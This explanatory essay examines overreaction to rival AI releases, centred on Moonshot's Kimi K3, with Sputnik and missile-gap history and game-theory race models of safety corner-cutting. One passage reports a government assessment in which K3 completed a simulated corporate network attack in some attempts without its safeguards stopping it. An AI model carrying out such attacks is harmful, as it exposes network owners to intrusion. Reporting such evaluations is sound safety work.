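# How public overreaction to rival AI releases distorts safety and policy decisions

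## What counts as an overreaction to a rival's AI release

AI companies release new models every few weeks, and occasionally one is clearly better or cheaper than most observers expected from its maker. These surprises, which in recent years have most often come from China, can affect share prices, political speeches and company plans within days. Some responses last much longer than the news that prompted them, especially when a government changes a rule or a company drops a safety test, so it matters whether the response was proportionate.

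On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released a model named Kimi K3. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by stating that America's commanding lead in advanced AI "is gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), however, put K3 at least four months behind the best American models in *On Kimi K3*, with a median guess of six months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated a lag of about four to five months.

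### Some vocabulary

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text, images and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. In July 2026, the most capable models available to the public were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

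Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Moonshot promised to publish K3's 2.8 trillion parameters by 27 July. The leading American companies keep their best weights on their own servers and sell access. Publishing weights matters for safety because the developer cannot recall them afterwards, and users can remove any refusals it trained into the model.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Most benchmarks have right answers, but the evaluator Arena ranks models by human preference. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in Arena's blind test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) preferred K3 to every leading American model.

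Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese labs advance only through distillation. The dispute matters to the race because a company that learns mainly from a leader's outputs can stay close behind without being able to overtake.

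Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, chiefly to China. They are meant to limit access to computing power, which developers need to train models and run them for customers. A shortage of chips can also lead developers to use computing power more efficiently. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the controls a likely cause of the efficiency of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025.

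### Judging by what people could know

An overreaction is a change in prices, policy or plans larger than the new information justified at the time, given what people already knew. The word therefore needs a standard of comparison. De Bondt and Thaler (1985), in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, took theirs from Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief. In its simplest form:

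odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the news is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that on 15 July 2026 an analyst gave a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that Moonshot's next model would match the American frontier overall. That model, K3, then comes first in Arena's front-end ranking. Say this result is three times as likely from a model that has caught up as from one that is six months behind but good at web pages. The odds rise to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. With these invented numbers, an analyst who jumps to near-certainty has overreacted and one who stays at 10% has underreacted, whatever anyone later learns about K3.

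Hindsight can be a misleading test of overreaction, especially with share prices. De Bondt and Thaler took the 35 New York shares that had done worst over three years and followed them for the next three. On average, these shares beat the market by 19.6%, which De Bondt and Thaler interpreted as a recovery from excessive pessimism. *Measuring Abnormal Performance* (1991) offers another explanation. A company whose shares have collapsed carries more debt relative to its value, so it is riskier, and investors require a higher return for holding its shares. Under this explanation, the later gains don't involve a mistake by investors. Similarly, a rebound in AI shares a week after a fall is only weak evidence that the fall was too large.

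### Three tests

Nobody can calculate the proper response to a model release exactly, but asking three questions catches many of the errors. Did the release fit a trend that was already visible? Did the conclusion follow from the evidence cited for it? Would the action people urged have been sensible across the range of plausible gaps between the rivals? The claim that America had lost its lead is a simple case to test them on.

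The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, had found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by between four and fourteen months. A strong Chinese model in mid-2026 was therefore to be expected, and K3's preliminary score fell exactly on the Chinese trend line, according to Mowshowitz. K3 was unsurprising, but that doesn't make it unimportant, and Mowshowitz also thought the gap was the smallest it had been.

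The inference was weaker. Axios relied on two Arena rankings, one for front-end coding and one for text in general, where K3 had passed Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was no longer Anthropic's best model. First place in front-end coding supports the claim that people like the web pages K3 makes, but it could not have supported a claim about AI as a whole, even if K3 had later done well at everything else. The Decoder reported that K3 answered about 39% of the questions in the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark on which some American models came close to 90%. Moonshot AI had already conceded on release day, in its announcement *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

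Suppose a company is considering skipping a month of safety testing to stay ahead of a rival. Estimates of the gap in July ran from about six weeks to eleven months, depending on the index and on whether unreleased models counted. With a six-month lead, the company doesn't need the extra month. With a six-week lead, the month would help, but the company must still believe that it matters more than finding the faults the tests would have revealed. By contrast, the decision by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test K3's hacking ability before its weights became public made sense at any of the estimated gaps.

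### Five different gaps

Axios's second argument is stronger. A model near the frontier that costs 40% less than Opus 4.8, and that customers can run on their own machines, may threaten American companies' prices without being the best in the world. This claim about cost and adoption can be true even if the claim about ability is false. Much of the confusion after a surprise release comes from mixing up the two kinds of claim.

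"Capability gap" normally means how far one developer's or country's best model trails another's in ability, usually in months. The size of the gap depends on the measure used. For K3, scaling01 estimated a gap of about a month and a half on an index weighted towards everyday agent and coding work, and about five months on Epoch AI's broader measure.

Price comparisons can also mislead, because models differ in how many tokens (the fragments of text they read and write) they use for a job. Fortune (2026) gave K3's price as $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable. K3 was also modestly cheaper per token than GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Decoder put its cost per task at about $0.94, close to Sol's. Much of the commentary shortened "cheaper per token" to "cheaper". The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) did call K3 materially cheaper per task, so the early figures were not settled.

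Computing power determines how many copies of a model a company can run and how large its next one can be. Moonshot's model was close to the frontier, but the company had to pause new subscriptions in the first days after release because it could not serve the demand. In January 2025, many people wrongly concluded from DeepSeek's low training cost that computing power no longer mattered much. Benjamin Todd, whose reply Mowshowitz quoted in *DeepSeek*, pointed out that the same techniques with ten times the computing power would produce a much better model.

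A country could also lead in AI adoption while trailing in capability. By late 2025 China had overtaken the United States in downloads of open models, according to figures from the investment firm a16z cited by Fortune (2025). Downloads don't show whose models are better, since nobody can download the strongest American ones. The analyst Kyle Chan distinguished adoption from capability in testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, arguing that China's policymakers want AI to spread through manufacturing, health care and public services, while the country's best models lag by several months or more.

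Unreleased models are the hardest to account for. RANE wrote that K3 exceeded or nearly matched the most advanced "publicly released" American models, and noted that the comparison left out Anthropic's Mythos, which the public could not use. Without the words "publicly released", the claim would be unsupported. According to scaling01's projection, Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos eleven months after Anthropic announced it. However, Chinese developers' unreleased models are also unknown to outsiders. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, called it arrogant to assume that Chinese developers had nothing better in private.

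### Prices, speeches, laws and plans

Reactions differ as much as gaps do, and it helps to judge market prices, political speech, law and regulation, and company plans separately.

Share prices are the first thing to move after a rival's release. When K3 appeared, Google fell 4.4% in a day and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, fell more than 2%. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect, which need not depend on which country leads in AI. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that K3 had revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, while analysts still expected demand for computing power to grow. Customers need chips to run a very large open model, so selling Nvidia could have been a mistake even if China had caught up completely.

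Political speech is nearly as quick and has few consequences for the speaker. According to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, predicted at a congressional hearing that whoever had the best models on the best infrastructure would probably win the 21st century. Laws and regulations take longer and are harder to undo, and company plans fall somewhere in between. In Mowshowitz's account, DeepSeek's free app, which displayed the model's reasoning as it worked, pushed American developers to show their own models' reasoning and bring releases forward.

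These reactions can go wrong independently, and even in opposite directions. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, describes how American technology shares fell sharply on the Monday after DeepSeek's app took off, then partly recovered later that week. In the same collection of views, Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations judged that DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from loopholes in the enforcement of export controls. If he was right, investors may have overreacted that week even though officials had done too little to enforce the controls.

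### Underreaction

Underreaction is the opposite error, in which prices, policy or plans change less than the information justified. It is harder to notice because little or nothing happens. In June 2026, a month before K3's release, intelligence leaders of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would dramatically speed up cyber threats within months. Axios reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations.

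After a few false alarms it is natural to decide to ignore them all. An experiment by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gives a reason not to. In its simplest part they told 500 people that two possibilities were equally likely and then gave them a signal that pointed to the right one with a known probability *p*. By Bayes' rule a participant should then believe the favoured possibility with probability *p*. When *p* lay below 60%, people became too confident. From about 67% upwards they were not confident enough. The authors fitted a curve:

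perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

People overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, where strength is the logarithm of the odds and the switch comes at a *p* of about 64%. The same pattern appears in more than five million sports bets and in the prices of options on the American stock market, where people have money at stake. None of this evidence concerns AI news. If it carries over, people will overreact to a single leaderboard and underreact to a careful evaluation, and discounting all news would correct the first error but worsen the second.

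The other reason is that defenders of a hospital network care about what an attacker's model can do, and its lag behind the frontier measures only how long they have to prepare. For open models that time has been shrinking. UK AISI put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. K3 was on trend and well behind the best American systems. Even so, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Mowshowitz thought Axios was plainly wrong but still gave about a 10% chance that people would come to regret the release of K3's weights, and holding both views seems right to me.

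### Who gains from alarm, and who from reassurance

Some people benefit from each error. Alarm helps American developers and investors who want lighter safety rules or money for their own kind of model. For example, a16z, which invests in AI companies, accompanied its download figures with a call for more American spending on open models. Alarm also helps officials who favour a harder line on China, and news outlets profit from it. Chinese officials embraced K3 as proof of home-grown innovation, though Li (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that some Chinese developers doubted the success story. Moonshot, meanwhile, told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

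Reassurance about the American lead in AI benefits companies whose valuations depend on that lead and officials who want to show that export controls work. It also helps advocates of stricter safety rules, whose case is easier to make if the country can safely slow down. Similar estimates can be used to reassure or to alarm. Policymakers took comfort from a Chinese lag of six to twelve months, while David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the United States led by only six to nine months.

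Someone's motive for making a claim can be a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House before joining OpenAI, wrote that K3 was a very good model and that distillation could not explain away its performance. He also predicted that the administration would discourage businesses from using Chinese open models. Critics treated the post as lobbying for his employer, although it first praised a competitor.

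## Sputnik, the missile gap and AlphaGo, 1957 to 2017

People who want to stress the importance of a rival's AI release often call it a "Sputnik moment", meaning an achievement that shows their own country is falling behind. The phrase refers to the Soviet Union's launch of the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957. Sputnik 1 weighed 184 pounds and did little except transmit a beep.

The rocket that launched Sputnik mattered more than the satellite. In August the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Sputnik made that announcement hard to dismiss, because a rocket that can reach orbit can also reach the United States. But Sputnik did not show how many such missiles the Soviet Union had, or that the country led in science and weapons generally. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*,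 by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, describes the missile as unwieldy. It needed a massive infrastructure, and the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location.

### What Eisenhower knew and could not say

President Eisenhower had expected a Soviet satellite. In two estimates before October 1957, the CIA had assessed when one might fly. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, later recalled him saying he had worried about such a launch for three years or more. According to Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Goodpaster added that Eisenhower cared mainly about what the launch revealed of Soviet long-range missiles. Sputnik had also crossed many borders without drawing a diplomatic protest. *One Small Ball in the Air*, a history of that month, quotes the defence official Donald Quarles telling Eisenhower on 8 October that the Russians had "done us a good turn"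 by establishing that satellites could fly over other countries. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite.

Eisenhower also had evidence that his critics lacked. The U-2, a secret spy plane, had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. One flight found the ICBM test site three weeks before the August announcement, and another flew over it two days after the announcement. A radar in Turkey tracked the missile tests. Congress did not know about the U-2 flights. On 9 October Eisenhower assured reporters that Sputnik contained "no additional threat to the United States", as NASA's history records, but he could not cite the flights as evidence without exposing them.

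The U-2 had photographed the Soviet test ranges but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might station finished missiles. Eisenhower therefore knew a good deal about Soviet testing but much less about deployment, which was in dispute for the next four years.

### Whose alarm was it?

Polls from the time suggest that Sputnik shocked Americans less than the traditional account claims. In that account, which Dickson retells for PBS in *A Blow to the Nation*, the launch shocked the whole country. A year after the launch, the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the polls at a seminar recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). In one national sample, 13% believed that the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, and 46% that it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65% thought that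 the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days. A survey in Baltimore found that only about 17% had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the many articles published after the launch hardly changed that figure.

Michael concluded that if Sputnik caused any trauma, it was in Washington. Officials mistook the amount of newspaper coverage for the level of public concern. Begley's *The Real Sputnik Story* likewise holds that politicians and the press turned the satellite into a symbol of Soviet superiority within a week.

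Still, nearly half of that national sample thought the country was behind, and the journalist Samuel Lubell found misgivings beneath the calm in New Jersey. Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported that American prestige abroad had taken a severe blow and that allies feared a shift in the military balance.

American concern grew in November, when the much heavier Sputnik 2 carried a dog into space, and again in December, when an American satellite rocket exploded on its launch pad. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, the outcry in the American press had helped convince the Soviet leadership to go ahead with Sputnik 2. If so, public alarm over the first Sputnik helped bring about a second launch that made the alarm seem justified.

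### From bombers to missiles

The belief in a missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint. On 13 July 1955 American attachés in Moscow counted 28 of the new Bison bombers in an air display. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They estimated that the Soviet Union could have some 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s, based on the factory's floor space, an assumed second shift and a second factory yet to be built. Five hundred was also roughly the number they thought the Soviet Union would need to attack the United States.

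CIA economists then checked the bombers' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed, so the forecast was about double what it should have been.

Sputnik ended the dispute over the bomber forecast. The intelligence agencies dropped the forecast but kept the belief behind it, that the Soviet Union wanted a large force able to strike America. In November 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. According to Kaplan, the Air Force had in effect replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. A further estimate in December brought the date forward to between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to an internal review filed in CIA's *History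 of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The United States was planning to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. The "gap" was the difference between this American plan and a guess about the Soviet one.

The Gaither report, which a committee of outside experts delivered to Eisenhower that November, gave the guess more weight. The committee feared that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground, and it urged the Air Force to disperse and shelter them. It had no way of knowing where the missile numbers had come from. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Air Force secretary who hoped to be president, became the most vocal advocate of publishing the report.

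In August 1958 Symington brought Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile, to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. The CIA had counted six Soviet ICBM tests, and Lanphier insisted that the true number was much higher. He reasoned that a missile needs at least 20 tests before anyone can rely on it, so a country about to deploy hundreds must have run more than six. The reasoning was sound, but it could equally have led him to doubt the forecast of hundreds of missiles. An inquiry found no missing tests, and over the following months Dulles and his staff came to accept that the forecast was wrong.

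### Forecast and fact

By August 1959 the Soviet Union had carried out 25 missile tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of American missile experts had expected. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. Intelligence officers lowered their forecast in February 1960, but not by enough. Their *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, reports that an exhaustive re-examination had failed to settle the facts of missile production. For planning purposes, the officers still assumed that about ten missiles had been ready by 1 January.

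The table compares that estimate with the number of launchers analysts later established. The figures come from a classified CIA history reprinted by Bird and Bird.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast, February 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

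John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The official forecast for mid-1961 was still substantially unchanged on election day, the CIA's review confirms, so he was not inventing the gap. But he had reason to know the forecast was uncertain. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had told him in July about the agencies' differing estimates, according to Military Wiki. The next joint estimate, in August, had 36 dissenting footnotes. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy expected 200 Soviet missiles, Dulles 400 and the Air Force 700.

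That same month the first successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Analysts needed coverage on this scale because they could show that the country had few missiles only by looking everywhere it might have put them. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing and that his ICBM force barely existed. In June the joint estimate for mid-1961 was still 50 to 100 launchers, and the Air Force's was at least 120. By 21 September, after more photographs, the joint estimate had fallen to 10 to 25, which was still too high. The United States had been ahead by 1961 at the latest, and Bird and Bird think probably as early as 1959.

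### Why the estimates were so high

The largest single error was assuming that the Soviet Union would widely deploy the rocket that launched Sputnik. Analysts assumed this because the rocket worked well in tests, but Soviet leaders had decided, probably in 1958, to build only a few and wait for a second generation that was smaller and easier to fuel. Observing the tests would not have revealed that decision. Meanwhile, Khrushchev was announcing mass production, and in 1959 CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact.

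The analysts also struggled to interpret searches that found nothing. They argued that missile bases might exist even though they had found no evidence of them, which was reasonable while their cameras had covered only part of the country. But a CIA analyst, Roland Inlow, calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Work on that scale should have left traces, so each further search that found none should have lowered the forecast. The Air Force instead concluded that the searches were missing something. Officers of its Strategic Air Command showed visitors charts of missiles supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

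The Air Force also had an interest in high estimates, because a large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would run. The Army and Navy competed for the same money and gave the lowest estimates. But self-interest explains only part of the error, since the CIA had no missile program to promote and its estimates were also far too high. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions. Their estimates were closer on ICBMs but rather poor on shorter-range missiles.

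The Navy's low figures also came from a head of intelligence who had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. His colleagues had good reason to discount him, but this time his figures were closer to the truth than theirs.

Some of those who made the estimates knew how little evidence they had. In a note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote that the evidence on deployment was so fragmentary that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but he felt obliged to because the threat was so serious. The CIA (1961) conceded in an annex to that June's estimate that it relied heavily on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking. Little of this doubt reached the public. It didn't even reach the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute, whose strategists tested their conclusions against what they took to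 be cautious assumptions of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles. They did not know that some intelligence officers expected only 50.

### What the alarm produced

Much of the US response to Sputnik did lasting good. In September 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put more than $1 billion into science, mathematics and languages. The civilian space agency NASA opened that October, and the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund high-risk research. The Irish Times' *Will the US respond to AI rivals in the same way* describes an effect on schools that few people had foreseen. Publishers had been quietly removing evolution from biology textbooks, and a federally backed series made it central again in 1963. Within five years half of American secondary pupils were using one of the books.

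Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that the government started or accelerated at the same time. Some precautions, such as spreading bombers over more bases, made sense whatever the size of the Soviet force. A race to match 500 missiles that did not exist is harder to justify. The essay *Are you really in a race?* compares this race to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany, which had decided against a comparable programme. In both cases, well-meaning experts joined a race because they were wrong about their rival.

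Such comparisons can be criticised for relying on hindsight. The physicists of 1939 could not know what Germany would decide, and wrongly assuming that it had no bomb programme could have done enormous harm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also accepted that some sprints for new weapons are justified, and recommended vigorous intelligence gathering. Given what people knew at the time, the first forecasts after Sputnik were a forgivable error. The later ones are harder to excuse, because the expected tests and bases had by then been missing for two years.

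The Soviet Union did eventually build up its missile force. A later estimate published by the State Department put the force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, so anyone who had concluded in 1961 that the Soviet missile threat was a hoax would have been wrong within three years.

Because this record is mixed, people use "Sputnik moment" as both praise and warning. Those who call for one usually have the schools and NASA in mind, while those who fear one are thinking of the missile gap. A good result doesn't show that the alarm was accurate, since better science teaching would have been worth paying for even if the Soviet Union had never launched anything.

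### AlphaGo and China's plan

The best-known use of the phrase in AI before 2025 was about China. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it won three straight games against Ke Jie of China, whom many considered the best player in the world. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan set goals for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

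Observers linked the Go defeat to the plan almost at once. Three days after the plan appeared, Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017), citing the New York Times, reported that the defeat had been a Sputnik moment for China. In August, CNAS's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* (2017) called AlphaGo the second Sputnik. The investor Kai-Fu Lee then made the story famous in a book. The extract published by TVO notes that the plan came less than two months after Ke resigned his last game.

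Ke's loss to AlphaGo cannot have started China's national AI plan, though it may have affected the plan's final wording or the attention it received. On 1 September 2016, eight months before the match, the Chinese Academy of Engineering held a meeting of experts to plan a national AI strategy to 2030, which the Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) announced the meeting because one of the university's deans had joined the group.

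AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol probably did strengthen the case for the programme, but that case was already gaining support, and no available document shows how much difference the match made. The meeting took place about six months after the match, and engineers who argued for the programme in 2016 mentioned AlphaGo. They also pointed to the spread of sensors and big data, to American companies buying AI start-ups, and to their academy's existing work on intelligent cities and manufacturing. The chairmen of two Chinese technology companies, Baidu and iFlytek, had been urging the government to make AI a national strategy.

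Accounts also differ on whether the Chinese public watched the defeat live. Newsweek (2019), drawing on Lee's account, reported that most of China was watching as Ke lost, but Axios had reported that Beijing blocked live coverage of the match.

Specialists who studied the plan had another reason to doubt the space-race comparison. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* contrasts it with the American Moon programme, which had one clear goal. The Chinese document was closer to a wish list, with some passages included to avoid conflict between government departments, although real political effort had gone into it. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* allowed that the timing might be a coincidence, and noted that people had since begun to call the plan a Sputnik moment for Washington. Each country could now use the other's response to justify its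 own.

### How far the analogy fits AI models

The comparison returned in January 2025 with DeepSeek's R1 and again in July 2026 with Kimi K3. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) argues that officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that the race is real. The missile gap was partly circular in this way. In both cases, people also judged everything the rival might have by one impressive demonstration, and those best placed to interpret it often had budgets or elections at stake.

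But the Soviet state kept its rocket secret. No American had seen a Soviet ICBM, and CIA scientists had to infer its size and weight from radar tracks and radio signals. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies that want customers, and they publish their models' weights, so American laboratories can run their own tests and borrow useful techniques. The missile gap took nearly four years to resolve, while users were comparing K3 with its American rivals within a day of its release.

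This openness also weakens the idea that one side can pull away in a race. Lawfare gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. AI also has no finish line comparable to reaching orbit or landing on the Moon.

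When a model's weights are published, analysts can quickly test what it does, but they can't measure what its developer has kept back or how much computing power the developer has to run copies. Kent was in a similar position in 1961. In his note that year, he was confident about the performance of the Soviet missile, which his analysts had watched in flight, but very unsure how many there were.

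Sputnik was also a first, whereas the Chinese models followed American ones of similar or greater ability. Huw Roberts made this objection in RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published after DeepSeek's release, and described two ways China might really overtake the United States. Its researchers could succeed with a different technical approach, such as brain-inspired AI, while American companies spent everything on larger models. Or its companies could put cheap AI to better use across the economy. Americans would notice the second only slowly, and there might never be a single event that alarmed them.

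## What learning a rival's position does to safety: race models since 2013 and an experiment of 2026

A mistaken belief about Soviet missiles led the United States to build more missiles. In AI, the usual fear is that a developer who thinks a rival is close will spend less time on testing. Since 2013 researchers have studied this fear with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models describe imaginary teams but make the assumptions explicit. In these models, even true information about a rival can make a race more dangerous.

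### A race between imaginary teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down:

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

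A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead of 1 is just large enough for a team to take every precaution without falling behind. For example, if full precautions would delay a team by ten months, a lead of 0.4 is a lead of four months.

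Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D* (the paper writes ∆). The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level below *s* − *D*, so the most it can expect from winning is just under *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays only if

*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to *s* > *D*/*e*

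The leader can raise its safety as far as *D*/*e* without tempting the follower to cut corners and overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

*s* = the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*

Armstrong and colleagues give this result with only a sentence of explanation, and the algebra here fills in the steps.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower could win by dropping its own safety level just below 0.1, but its AI would then have less than a 10% chance of working. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1 to the follower, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The leader accepts a 50% chance of disaster even with a perfectly accurate view of its rival.

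### Misjudging the lead

Armstrong and colleagues' formula can illustrate how a mistaken belief about the lead might raise the risk of disaster, though they did not study such beliefs. Suppose the true lead is still 0.4 but the leader believes it is 0.1. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 87.5%. The extra risk does not help the leader win, because it would have won at 0.5. At 0.125, the follower could not catch it even by dropping every precaution.

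The July 2026 estimates of Kimi K3's lag differed enough for this to matter. If full precautions delay the leader by ten months and enmity is 0.8 (both invented figures), a leader who believes the lowest estimate, about six weeks, takes less than a fifth of the possible precautions, while one who believes the highest, eleven months, takes them all.

Overestimating the lead can also make disaster more likely. A leader who believes its lead is 0.6 when it is really 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.75. A follower who knows the true gap can then win with a safety level just under 0.35, which raises the chance of disaster to about 65%. A much larger overestimate does less harm. If the leader is so confident that it takes every precaution, it loses to a follower with a safety level of about 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%, below the figure for accurate beliefs. In both cases, the leader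 loses the race because it dismissed its rival as hype.

Other researchers have modelled misjudgement directly. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Stafford, Trager and Dafoe for the point that a state that overestimates a rival can invest too much in capability, which raises the risk above its level under complete information. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up.

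### Why true information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. In the second, which the paper calls private information, each team knows only its own. In the third, called public information, every team knows every team's capability. A team could be unsure of its own capability because researchers in 2013 had a fair idea of their resources but very little idea of how hard AI was to build.

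Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety, but cutting corners can decide the winner when µ is small. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Range of capability | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
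|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| µ = 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |

In both rows, safety is highest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Each team then thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly would raise that chance a little, but it would also make the team's AI less safe in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. At µ = 2, this is never worth it.

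When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones start to cut safety. A team's safety level rises with its capability, so the winner can be reckless only if every team is weak. Under public information, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are. As µ grows, close races become less common, but races in which every team is weak decline faster. This is why public information is the most dangerous condition at µ = 2, although it is slightly safer than private information at µ = 1.

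Bostrom had earlier coined the term "information hazard" for harm from spreading true information, and the race model provides an example. The hazard is an average over many possible races. In any particular race, the leader may learn that the follower is far behind, and can then take every precaution without losing.

The result complicates the idea of overreaction, because the leader in this race model cuts safety after correctly concluding that a rival's strong new AI system has narrowed the gap. That may be terrible for everyone, but measuring the gap more accurately would not prevent it.

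Armstrong and colleagues also recommended building trust and sharing discoveries, because lower enmity reduces the danger in all three information conditions. They recommended mergers as well, since additional teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is a race with private information and a wide range of capability, where more competitors make a weak winner less likely.

### How much a small lead matters

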